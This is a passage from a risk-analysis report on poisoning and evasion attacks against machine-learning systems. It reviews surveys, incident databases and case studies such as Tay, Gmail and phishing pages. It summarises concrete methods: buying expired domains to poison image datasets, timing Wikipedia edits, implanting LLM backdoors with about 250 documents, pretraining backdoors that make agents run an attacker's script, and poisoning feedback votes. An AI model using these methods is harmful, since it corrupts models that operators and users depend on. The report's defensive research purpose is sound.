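where s is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost. If n people try in a year, and their attempts are independent, the likelihood that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

A hundred attempts with a 5% chance each have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two attempts with a 50% chance each. So an attack that usually fails can be the more likely one to succeed overall if anyone on the internet can try it. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they overstate the likelihood when people copy the same trick and tend to succeed or fail together.

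The number of research papers on an attack is a poor guide to its likelihood, because it measures none of the four factors. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe hundreds of poisoning papers that assume reach, meaning that the attacker can change the training data, and then examine how much harm follows, how to hide it or how to stop it. Motive and cost hardly come up either, because the researchers attack their own models on their own machines. A single paper can report a useful success rate under stated conditions, but the likelihood of an attempt does not rise in proportion to the number of papers. The count may even be lower for more likely attacks, since an attack that any spammer can manage unaided gives researchers little to write about.

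### What outsiders can touch

The best figures on attackers' access come from a survey of people who work on AI systems in industry. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of this anonymous 43-question survey, which ran from April to July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and Slack groups, and did not pay them. They excluded people who only worked with tools such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question, and about half had models in production. Participants with several projects had to choose one and answer only about that project.

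The researchers used a questionnaire to ask whether a third party could access the training data or the model's parameters, inputs and outputs. They then used the answers to work out which attacks were possible.

| What a third party could do | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|
| Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Query the model | 39.5% |
| See the model's outputs | 49.1% |
| Get the model's parameters | 7.7% |
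| Meet the conditions for black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Meet the conditions for white-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Both reach the training data and send inputs, as a backdoor requires | 4.7% |

Participants were six times as likely to report that outsiders could query their model as that outsiders could reach its training data. A quarter of participants left at least one access question blank, and blanks count as "no" because the percentages are shares of the whole sample. But 71.6% said that outsiders could not reach the training data, so the true share with accessible training data cannot exceed 28.4%, and missing answers do not explain the gap. Grosse and colleagues put the sampling error at about six percentage points.

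According to these answers, only about one project in 25 gave outsiders the white-box access that worst-case evasion tests assume. An operator who uses a white-box success rate as s in the formula will therefore usually overestimate the danger.

### Indirect routes to the training data

The 6.6% covers only direct access to the finished training set. An attacker can also poison the data without that access, by editing a web page that the operator later copies. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources such as the internet, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from such sources.

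Attackers can also poison a system through third-party models. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned such models, meaning they trained them a little further on their own data, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Cinà and colleagues describe a common form of fine-tuning in which the operator keeps the downloaded model's way of representing inputs and trains only a new final layer, so anything a poisoner has built into the representation stays. They also describe operators who outsource all of the training to another company. These operators can check the finished model's accuracy on held-out data, but a model with a well-made backdoor passes that check.

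These routes greatly extend an attacker's reach, but they are poorly suited to targeting a particular victim. Someone who poisons a public dataset harms whoever downloads it. A rival bidder who wants one webmail service to filter out one tender cannot know whether that service will ever train on the poisoned page. Public poisoning suits attackers who don't mind which model they damage or who want to influence many models at once, and an operator should count only those attackers when estimating motive.

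### Budgets in papers and budgets in practice

Grosse and colleagues also used existing literature surveys to compare the answers with the assumptions in attack papers. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three it altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, it altered between 10% and 30%. Fewer than 10.7% of participants took that large a share of their data from public sources. This figure is an estimate because the questionnaire and the papers used different brackets. The real overlap with the papers' assumptions must be smaller still, since no attacker controls all the data an operator collects from the public.

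For black-box evasion the relevant budget is the number of queries, the test inputs an attacker can send while searching for one that works.

| Queries | Evasion papers that assume this many | Participants who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| No limit | 11 | 15.6% |

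Operators who give outsiders access tend to allow either a handful of queries or an unlimited number. Most papers that give a definite figure fall between 100 and 1,000 queries, but limits in that range are among the rarest in practice. These attacks still matter, because one that needs 500 queries also works against a service with no limit. Nearly 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries (the sum of the last four rows).

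Query limits may constrain attackers less than the table suggests. Participants were asked how many outputs "a third party" could query over the model's lifetime, and one person with ten accounts may count as ten third parties. The middle column also relies on a 2021 overview of evasion attacks, and newer attacks may need fewer queries. However, 7.4% of participants accepted outsiders' inputs but showed them no outputs, which leaves attackers with only the substitute-model approach in those cases.

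### What the survey leaves open about online applications

Online applications are not typical of the 271 projects. A quarter of the participants gave outsiders no access at all, and many of their projects were presumably internal tools. Every online application takes input from outsiders, so nearly all of them give attackers the access that evasion needs. The 39.5% is better read as a rough guide to how many AI projects are exposed in the way that online applications are. It does not mean that a webmail filter has a 39.5% chance of facing evasion, or that it is six times as likely to suffer evasion as poisoning.

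The survey's wording also blurs who has access. It separates access within a company, counting clients as insiders, from access by third parties, meaning anyone. Respondents could choose "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". A marketplace whose reviewers all have accounts could fairly tick "under access control", even though those account holders are the people its operator has to worry about.

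The survey's most serious omission is a question about whether users' inputs, clicks or reports become training data. The manager of a spam filter that retrains weekly on recent mail could truthfully call the training set inaccessible because outsiders can't open the file, even though they write most of what goes into it. The 6.6% may therefore miss the systems that are easiest to poison. The survey also doesn't cover motive, cost or success, and its answers describe 2023, mostly in Europe and North America.

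### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini and colleagues estimated what it would cost to poison the public data that some operators train on. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing billions of pictures would be expensive and legally awkward. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired since the maintainer made the list, and anybody can buy them. The buyer then decides which picture each later downloader receives, while the caption stays the same.

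The researchers call this split-view poisoning. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year, or at least 0.05% for $1,000. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, so on the day it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

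To find out whether anybody still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. This made the model misclassify one chosen image 60% of the time.

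Their other attack exploits the timing of Wikipedia's official snapshots, which people use to train models. The process that makes the snapshots visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot keeps the edit even if they revert it soon afterwards. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they add that blocked addresses and limits on edits would probably keep a real attacker well below that. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they checked.

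These cost estimates are out of date. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if an image changes at all, and the most popular download tool can check them. Turning on the check protects an operator from split-view poisoning but also discards usable data. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and most of the mismatches seem to have innocent causes such as resizing. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their attack have no hashes. Low cost alone also doesn't make an attack likely. The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already used the domain trick and found none, which suggests that for a long time few people had a reason to spend even $60 on it.

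### Does the attacker need a share or a number?

Prices like these rest on the assumption that the attacker must poison a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) undermines that assumption for large language models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

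Inserting 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size tested, although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Likewise, when the researchers fine-tuned a trained assistant to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well the attack worked.

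This removes one reason for thinking poisoning unlikely, that a corpus is too big for one outsider to matter. If the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, the attacker's cost stays the same while the gain grows with the importance of the model. But the study is weaker evidence about likelihood than its headline suggests. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the attacker's access was again an assumption. They taught the model to produce gibberish, which is unusually simple to teach, and chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

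*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent issues a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The poison consisted of documents such as changelogs and forum answers that presented the command as the routine response to a certain trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, which is a fair measure for an agent that meets the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent read, the largest agent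 issued the command for 10.5% of prompts.

So a pretraining backdoor can survive post-training, at least in small models. But poisoning 0.1% of this corpus took 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run whose results the researchers call noisy. The figure of 250 documents seems to apply to behaviour that is easy to learn, and nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can implant harder behaviour.

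*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines poisoning during post-training, which outsiders seldom reach. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of 4,500, created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but a clean later stage deactivated it. An attacker therefore needs to know what the operator does after the poisoned stage, which an outsider usually cannot find out.

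### Planted web pages

How would 250 documents get into a training set? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the cheapest route they could think of, automated comments on other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many training sets, and simulated what would happen to a comment planted there. The probability that it ends up in the training data is a product of three:

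P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The filters remove most pages, though mainly because pages with comments are often of poor quality. Planted comments did not do significantly worse than natural ones. Advertisements, the other route studied, failed because archived pages do not include their text.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones through, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Only 3.4% of pages carry comments, so a bot that skips the rest would post more than 6,000 comments, which is a modest job for a spammer. This assumes that the sites' bot defences let the comments stand. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test this on live sites.

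The two results can't be combined as directly as the arithmetic implies. In the 2025 study, a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens and was mostly trigger and gibberish, while a planted comment averaged 37.5 words on a page about something else. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments have the same effect as 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. When the researchers simulated this step, gibberish fared badly, but about two-thirds of planted opinions came through.

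They then tested planted opinions, such as a preference for one car maker over another, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest raw model favoured the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean one did. Ordinary post-training cut the difference to 2.6 points. It removed more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the effect. The results may differ because the first experiment planted a general leaning and Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command tied to a trigger. Until somebody tests both at the scale of a commercial model, the claim that bigger models are easier to poison is too simple to base a risk estimate on.

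A planted page can affect people more quickly through the many assistants that search the web while answering, which may read it the same day. The page only has to come up in the search and change the model's answer. It does not have to survive filtering, join 249 others or last through post-training. Such a page counts as evasion, like the forged refund policy in a knowledge base. In the intrusion-detection experiment described earlier, a planted instruction worked far more often when its record was the only one retrieved than when clean records came with it. The chance of success against a web assistant therefore probably depends heavily on how many other pages it reads, which an attacker can influence by choosing a subject that few people write about.

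Poisoning training data is slow and its result is uncertain, so someone who wants an assistant to recommend a product next week has little reason to try it. It makes sense for an attacker who wants the effect to last after the page is gone, or to reach models that do not search the web.

### When users' feedback becomes training data

So far, this report has assumed that an outsider must work to gain access to training data, but a system that retrains on user feedback gives its users that access. Many providers of assistants let users mark an answer with a thumb up or down, and some use the marks to train the next version. *FDI* (2024) points out that earlier research on programming assistants studied attackers who hide bad code in public repositories, but overlooked user feedback, which malicious users can easily falsify.

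*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a user needs only to write prompts and vote on the answers. Because the attacker cannot write the answers, they ask the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then upvote the false one whenever it appears. The coin flip is needed because an upvote would give the training almost nothing to change if the model were certain to produce the false statement, and there would be nothing to upvote if it never did.

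The researchers simulated this on a model with seven billion parameters, using 2,000 feedback items, 200 of them from the attacker. The attack raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal from 5% to 65%. With invented financial news, 100 poisoned items had a clear effect. Even when they were mixed with 10,000 honest items, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. As in the 2025 study of pretraining, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share.

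When the model had to answer in its own words, the attack was much weaker for facts. Invented facts and news did not appear even with 40% of 5,000 items poisoned, and appeared in 16% of answers when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 items. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 poisoned items. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than making it believe something new. They did not test the attack on a commercial service, and a provider may well screen its votes. With a second training method, the rate in multiple-choice questions was about 11%.

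Feedback can also steer a system without any retraining. In *The Like Trap* (2026), the victims are AI agents that browse a simulated social feed and like posts, and the feed then shows them more posts similar to those they liked. The attack consists of 200 planted posts in five stages, each leading towards the next, and the agents' own likes move the feed through the stages. Posts from the last stage filled half of the ten visible places after 179 to 248 rounds of browsing, depending on the model behind the agents.

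In an application with a loop, then, anyone who can submit an input can also contribute training data, so poisoning is as accessible as evasion and an operator cannot start from the survey's 6.6%. The attacks still differ on the other three factors. An evader learns within seconds whether a message got through, can try again, and profits immediately. A poisoner has to wait for the next retraining, seldom learns which contributions had an effect, and changes the model for everyone, including competitors who would welcome the same change. A spammer therefore has good reason to prefer evasion. But someone who wants other people's mail blocked, or other people's questions answered wrongly, cannot achieve that by disguising their own messages, so poisoning through the loop may be their only option.

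The operator has some control over the price of an attack. In the simulated attack, one account can cast all 100 votes in an afternoon. If the service counts only one vote per account in each training run, and an account costs the $12 that the charger seller pays, the same 100 votes cost $1,200. This cap also discards most of the feedback from the service's most active honest users.

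## How likely each attack is: recorded incidents

One way to check a forecast based on access, motive and cost is to look at what has happened to systems already in use. Likelihood is the chance of an attack over a stated period, so estimating it from past attacks requires the number of attacks, the number of exposed systems and how long they were exposed. Published records contain incomplete counts of attacks and almost nothing on the other two.

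### What practitioners have seen

People who run a system may know of attacks that never became public. In an anonymous survey that preceded the one on access, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had, and the researchers asked them to describe what happened.

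| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as crypto-miners and botnets | 4 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |

Five of the 139 (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning, and some of these accounts are doubtful. One of the three evasion accounts concerned job applicants who "spam to optimize their strategy for job search". The other two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

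One of the poisoning accounts mentions only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Sabotaging labels is clearly poisoning, while stalling only delays a model. These attackers needed no access to the application, so a threat model that covered only its users would have missed them.

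The survey's five attacks split three to two, which is as even as five can be, so they give no reason to think evasion is more common than poisoning. Without the two doubtful cases, two poisoning attacks and one evasion attack remain.

The survey question covered any time in the past, so the 3.6% is not a yearly likelihood either. At least 56 of the participants worked for organisations that were still developing their models or moving them into production. If all five accounts came from the other 83 participants, the share among them would be 6%. The survey also counted people rather than attacks. Eight of the 24 had seen more than four circumventions each, and the answers add up to at least 70, so the descriptions cover at most a third of the events. The 139 participants were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would put the share anywhere from about 1.5%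 to 8%.

Participants also described relevant incidents when answering other questions. One had watched users submit comments to find out what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share the results so that others could get past them. This is preparation for evasion, but the participant mentioned it when asked about a privacy attack, and it is not among the three evasion accounts. When explaining why poisoning mattered to them, three participants said they had experienced it, a reason participants rarely gave for the other attacks. One of these three incidents may not have been an attack, as explained below.

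### What the databases count

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) compares nine collections of AI failure reports, run by several organisations, as of July 2026. The paper also proposes a way to report AI security incidents, which has become the basis of an industry standard. The largest collection, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries, and the smallest, a set of case studies by the US research organisation MITRE, has 31. Most of the nine cover other subjects as well as security, such as unfair or unethical uses of AI that involve no attacker, and most depend on press reports.

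Even a complete collection of incidents would leave out many attacks. Under the definition that Bieringer and colleagues adopt, an AI security incident must both compromise a system and lead to harm, for example to people's health, rights or property. An operator who finds poisoned data and deletes it before retraining has not had an incident under this definition. These omissions matter less for likelihood, which here counts only successful attacks, but they mean that incident records don't show how often people try.

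*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the nine collections that draws on anonymous reports. It combines earlier reports with newly gathered ones, but covers only 32 incidents. It traces many of these to a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. This helps in choosing defences, but the incidents can't be used to calculate a rate because the number of systems they came from is unknown.

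The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, is much larger. In August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Few journalists use either term, though, so the searches could have missed a story about spammers fooling a filter.

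The database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is about four reports per incident, so a count of reports partly measures press interest. The kinds of people who contribute have not changed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, describes the submitters as journalists, users and researchers, and does not list the operators, who hold the logs.

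Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, compiled 93 distinct threats to machine learning: 12 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from MITRE's case studies and 55 from research papers. The list helps an analyst avoid overlooking an attack, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because each threat appears once however often it occurred, and more than half of the entries come from research papers.

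*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) is the newest large count of recorded incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the top ten risks of software built on language models. Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records, used three language models to sort 6,639 of them into 20 categories, and corrected each category's count for classification errors. Prompt injection, which includes the hidden instructions described earlier, ranked 12th of 20, and the data were compatible with any rank from 4th to 18th.

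Lambros and Wilson concluded that they could not tell from their data what share of poisoning incidents the classifier was missing, so they ranked poisoning by expert vote alone. The classifier had probably put some of the missing cases in the wrong category. Only 13% of the records it filed under weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that retrieval systems search, belonged there, and Lambros and Wilson list poisoning among the things it confused with those weaknesses.

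Even if the records in this collection were well sorted, it would be hard to estimate an attack's likelihood by counting them. About 95% come from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which list reported flaws whether or not an attacker ever used them. A spammer who gets a message past a filter or votes in bad faith does not generate an entry there.

### Four cases

The recorded incidents are too few to rank poisoning and evasion by likelihood. Individual cases are better evidence of what attackers do, provided it is clear which attack took place.

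**Tay (2016).** Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and users soon got it to post racist messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, say that Tay "learned on-the-fly and was poisoned by Twitter users". They also call the episode "non-adversarial" from a machine-learning perspective, because the users were ordinary people who did no computation, but the definition of poisoning doesn't require any.

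Tay was certainly attacked, and the attack was probably at least partly poisoning, but the mechanism is uncertain. A chatbot may post something offensive because earlier conversations changed it, which is poisoning, or because a user has just induced it to repeat a phrase, which is not. The posts look the same from outside. Some accounts also class ordinary failures as attacks. Raff and colleagues include Google's 2015 image-labelling scandal, in which its software tagged two Black people as gorillas, although mislabelling an ordinary photograph is a model failure rather than an attack.

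**Gmail (reported in 2018).** In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing as head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes spammers who reported their own spam to Gmail as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let it through. This is poisoning through the retraining loop, using false labels. Bursztein calls it "model skewing" and says it was the most common type of poisoning his team saw.

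There is little doubt that the attempts were real, because Google can see which accounts cast the votes and which mail they voted for, and honest users have no reason to mark junk as legitimate in bulk. It is much less certain that any attempt changed how the filter classified mail, and an operator has little reason to publish whether one did. Even so, the case is strong evidence that strangers do try to poison online applications. It is also easy to overlook, since a survey of poisoning research by Wang and colleagues four years later marked no real-life example of poisoning, according to Raff and colleagues.

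**Proofpoint (2019).** Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's spam-filtering service wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. Eykholt and colleagues recount that the researchers sent the service many emails and trained a substitute model on the scores. They then designed messages that fooled the substitute and used them to evade the real filter.

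This was evasion, and the researchers described their method in detail. But they were testing the filter, so the case shows that the attack is feasible and is little evidence of how often criminals carry it out. The same is true of much of MITRE's collection, which includes demonstrations as well as crimes. Security researchers carried out the attacks in three of the four MITRE cases that Eykholt and colleagues discuss. In the fourth, in 2018, two fraudsters in China used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs into lifelike moving faces. They fed these to a facial recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera, and used the resulting false identities to issue fake tax invoices. That was evasion for money, but the fraudsters used brute force and did none of the modelling that the Proofpoint researchers did.

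**Phishing pages (2022).** The best evidence on everyday evasion comes from the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate company websites to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers and sent the pages it was unsure about to human analysts, whose decisions also helped to improve it. Apruzzese and colleagues studied its logs from July 2022 for the 40 most imitated brands. The detector handled hundreds of thousands of pages that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two researchers had to review 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion.

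Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it and 13 had no logo. Some pages used more than one method. These methods were crude and did not require gradients, the calculations most academic attacks use to work out how to change an input.

This was fairly clearly evasion, but the attackers' methods and motives are guesses. A missing logo, for example, may be a deliberate trick, or the attacker may not have bothered to add one. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could confirm how a page came about. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which showed some of the 100 pages to ordinary users, repeats the warning.

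The study is unusual in giving an approximate total against which to compare the number of attacks. If the second half of the uncertain pages resembled the first, there were about 200 evasive pages in the month, or no more than one in a thousand of the pages handled. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers searched only pages the detector was uncertain about and would have missed the most successful evasions, which it confidently classified as legitimate.

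A later, larger study also found that crude changes could defeat detectors. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Removing the logo was often enough to evade detection, and one site succeeded by writing "facebook" in capitals. Other sites removed the login form that some detectors look for, or closely imitated genuine logos. The researchers collected the sites from public reports and tested the detectors afterwards, so a failure shows that a page could evade a detector, but not that its maker intended it to.

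### Why the record may rank the attacks wrongly

Evasion usually produces an error that someone can see. A junk message reaches an inbox, the recipient complains, and an analyst can compare the message with the filter's verdict. Poisoning is harder to recognise because it makes the model worse, which can also happen without an attack. After the "invoice" and "meeting" attack on the toy spam filter, the operator would see more complaints about lost mail, but an ordinary shift in spammers' vocabulary could have the same effect. The usual remedy for such drift is to retrain on newer data, which would bring in more poison if the attacker is still sending it.

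Poisoning and configuration errors can be mistaken for each other. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported "something kind of like a poisoning attack". A single malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the last, and the team had to deal with it at deployment. The cause was a badly configured filter. If the team had not traced the problem, the incident could have entered a database as poisoning. A deliberate flood of near-identical samples could likewise have passed for a configuration error.

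Firms also have more reason to keep quiet about poisoning than evasion, because admitting that a model learned from an attacker raises doubts about what else it learned, while people expect some spam to get through. Bieringer and colleagues expect first-hand reports to become more common as laws require them, citing Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which obliges providers to report serious incidents. But that article covers the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not normally apply to a webmail filter or a marketplace's review screen.

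The press prefers incidents that readers can see. Tay's posts were public, shocking and easy to quote, whereas a review filter that has become slightly too lenient produces nothing so visible. New kinds of attack also take time to appear in any record. Lambros and Wilson report that experts ranked the poisoning of an AI agent's long-term memory 4th of 20, while it ranked 16th in the incident data. They attribute the gap to the newness of the threat, but difficulty in noticing such attacks would also produce it.

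The invented figures in this table illustrate how far unequal detection can distort the record of incidents. Suppose 100 attacks succeed against a group of applications in a year, 40 by evasion and 60 by poisoning.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 40 | 60 |
| Somebody notices a problem | 36 | 30 |
| The operator recognises it as an attack | 18 | 3 |
| The operator tells anyone outside | 6 | 1 |

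The public record then has six evasions for each poisoning, although poisoning was half as common again. Operators in the example are equally frank about both attacks, disclosing one recognised case in three. Evasion already leads by 36 to 30 among the problems that somebody notices. The lead grows to six to one at the next step, where operators have to tell an attack from ordinary decay and recognise half of the evasions but only a tenth of the poisonings. In general,

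recorded evasions / recorded poisonings = (Ne × de) / (Np × dp),

where Ne and Np are the true numbers of attacks, and de and dp the chances that an attack of each kind reaches the record. Here de is 15% and dp about 1.7%, a ninefold difference. The record puts evasion ahead whenever de/dp is greater than Np/Ne. An analyst who sees six recorded evasions for each poisoning can conclude that evasion is really more common only if evasion is less than six times as likely to come to light.

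The distortion can also make poisoning look more common, because evasion is often so routine that no one records it. If 20,000 disguised messages reach a webmail service's users in a year, the operator will probably treat them as the normal error rate and open no incident. One poisoning attack that blocks a customer's tender may produce a ticket, an investigation and a news story. A count of incidents would then include one poisoning attack and no evasion. An analyst comparing two counts therefore needs to know what each record treats as a single event, and whether someone had to judge an event remarkable before recording it.

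### From a count to a probability

Many operators will find no recorded poisoning of any application like theirs. How reassuring that is depends on how many applications somebody was watching and how well. If n similar applications each ran for a year, p is the yearly likelihood of a successful poisoning and d the chance that such an attack comes to light, then the probability of an empty record is

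(1 − pd)ⁿ.

If n applications run for a year with no recorded poisoning, and a fraction d of poisonings is detected, the 95% upper limit on the yearly likelihood p is about 3/(nd). With 100 applications and perfect detection, an empty record suggests that the likelihood is below 3% a year. If only one poisoning in ten is detected, the same record is compatible with anything up to 30%. The public databases can't be used for either calculation because nobody knows how many applications they cover.

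An operator's own logs are a better starting point, since the operator knows how many inputs arrived and over what period. To estimate evasion, the operator can follow the phishing study by having people examine a sample of inputs and then scaling up the result. The sample should include inputs that the model accepted with confidence as well as doubtful ones. To estimate poisoning, the operator can sample the votes, reports and labels used in the last training run and check them against the messages they refer to.

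The operator can also measure d directly by planting harmless poisoned batches in a test copy of the pipeline and counting how many the staff and monitors catch. If they catch four out of 20, d is about 20%. Finding one real poisoning during the year then suggests that about five happened, and finding none is compatible with as many as 15. These estimates are already very uncertain, and the true uncertainty is probably greater, because planted tests measure detection only of the kinds of poisoning the operator thought to plant.

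## How severe each attack is: reach, duration and recovery

An operator who concludes that a filter probably suffered one poisoning this year still has to work out how much damage it did. Severity depends on four things: how many decisions go wrong, for how long, how soon anyone notices, and what repair costs. If r is the number of extra wrong decisions a day, Tn the days until somebody notices and Tr the days from then until a repair takes effect, then

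wrong decisions = r × (Tn + Tr),

with the cost of the repair on top.

If a spammer gets 5,000 disguised messages into a webmail service's inboxes in one afternoon and then stops, the filter has made 5,000 wrong decisions, and the spammer had to send a message for each one. If a poisoner instead raises the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks by half a percentage point, a service that handles a million legitimate messages a day wrongly blocks 5,000 more of them each day. If the operator takes ten days to notice and two more to replace the model, the total is 60,000, even if the poisoner stopped work on the first day.

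The usual argument for treating poisoning as the more severe attack is that evasion harms only decisions on the inputs the attacker manipulates, while poisoning can harm decisions for every user until the operator replaces the model. This argument is sound for the webmail example, but it depends on features of that example that other systems lack.

### Both attacks on one heating system

McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, tried both attacks in people's homes. They built a heating application called Squid, which used a simple statistical model to learn how warm a household liked a room to be at a given energy price. The model learned from the new setting and the current price each time someone changed the temperature, then adjusted the temperature automatically as prices moved. Eighteen people in ten English households used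 Squid for seven weeks in early 2023. During the last four weeks, the researchers simulated six attacks on each household, two of each kind in the table.

| | Open poisoning | Hidden poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers did | Injected 40 false settings of 7.5°C or 10°C in 20 minutes | Injected the same settings over 60 minutes and hid the records | Tripled the energy prices the model received for five hours |
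| Households affected | Each separately | Each separately | All ten at once |
| How long the effect lasted | Until the household reset the model | Until the household reset the model | Five hours |
| Difficulty of noticing, according to participants | Easiest | Harder | Much the hardest |
| Main remedy | Reset the model | Reset the model | Switch to manual control and tell the provider |

The durations fit the usual argument, but the researchers designed the attacks to behave that way, so they are not findings. They do follow from how the model learns, because it gives old settings as much weight as new ones and keeps a separate record for each of five profiles, such as nights and weekends. Each user made about 52 adjustments over the seven weeks, or roughly one and a half per profile per week. At that rate, honest adjustments would take about half a year to match the 40 false ones.

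Evasion reached further than poisoning here, contrary to the usual argument. It harmed all ten households because they shared a price feed, while poisoning harmed one household at a time because each had its own models. Evasion also had a sizeable effect while it lasted. With Squid's starting settings, tripling the average price lowers the target temperature from about 19°C to about 13°C. An analyst therefore needs to find out which parts of a system its users share before deciding which attack reaches further.

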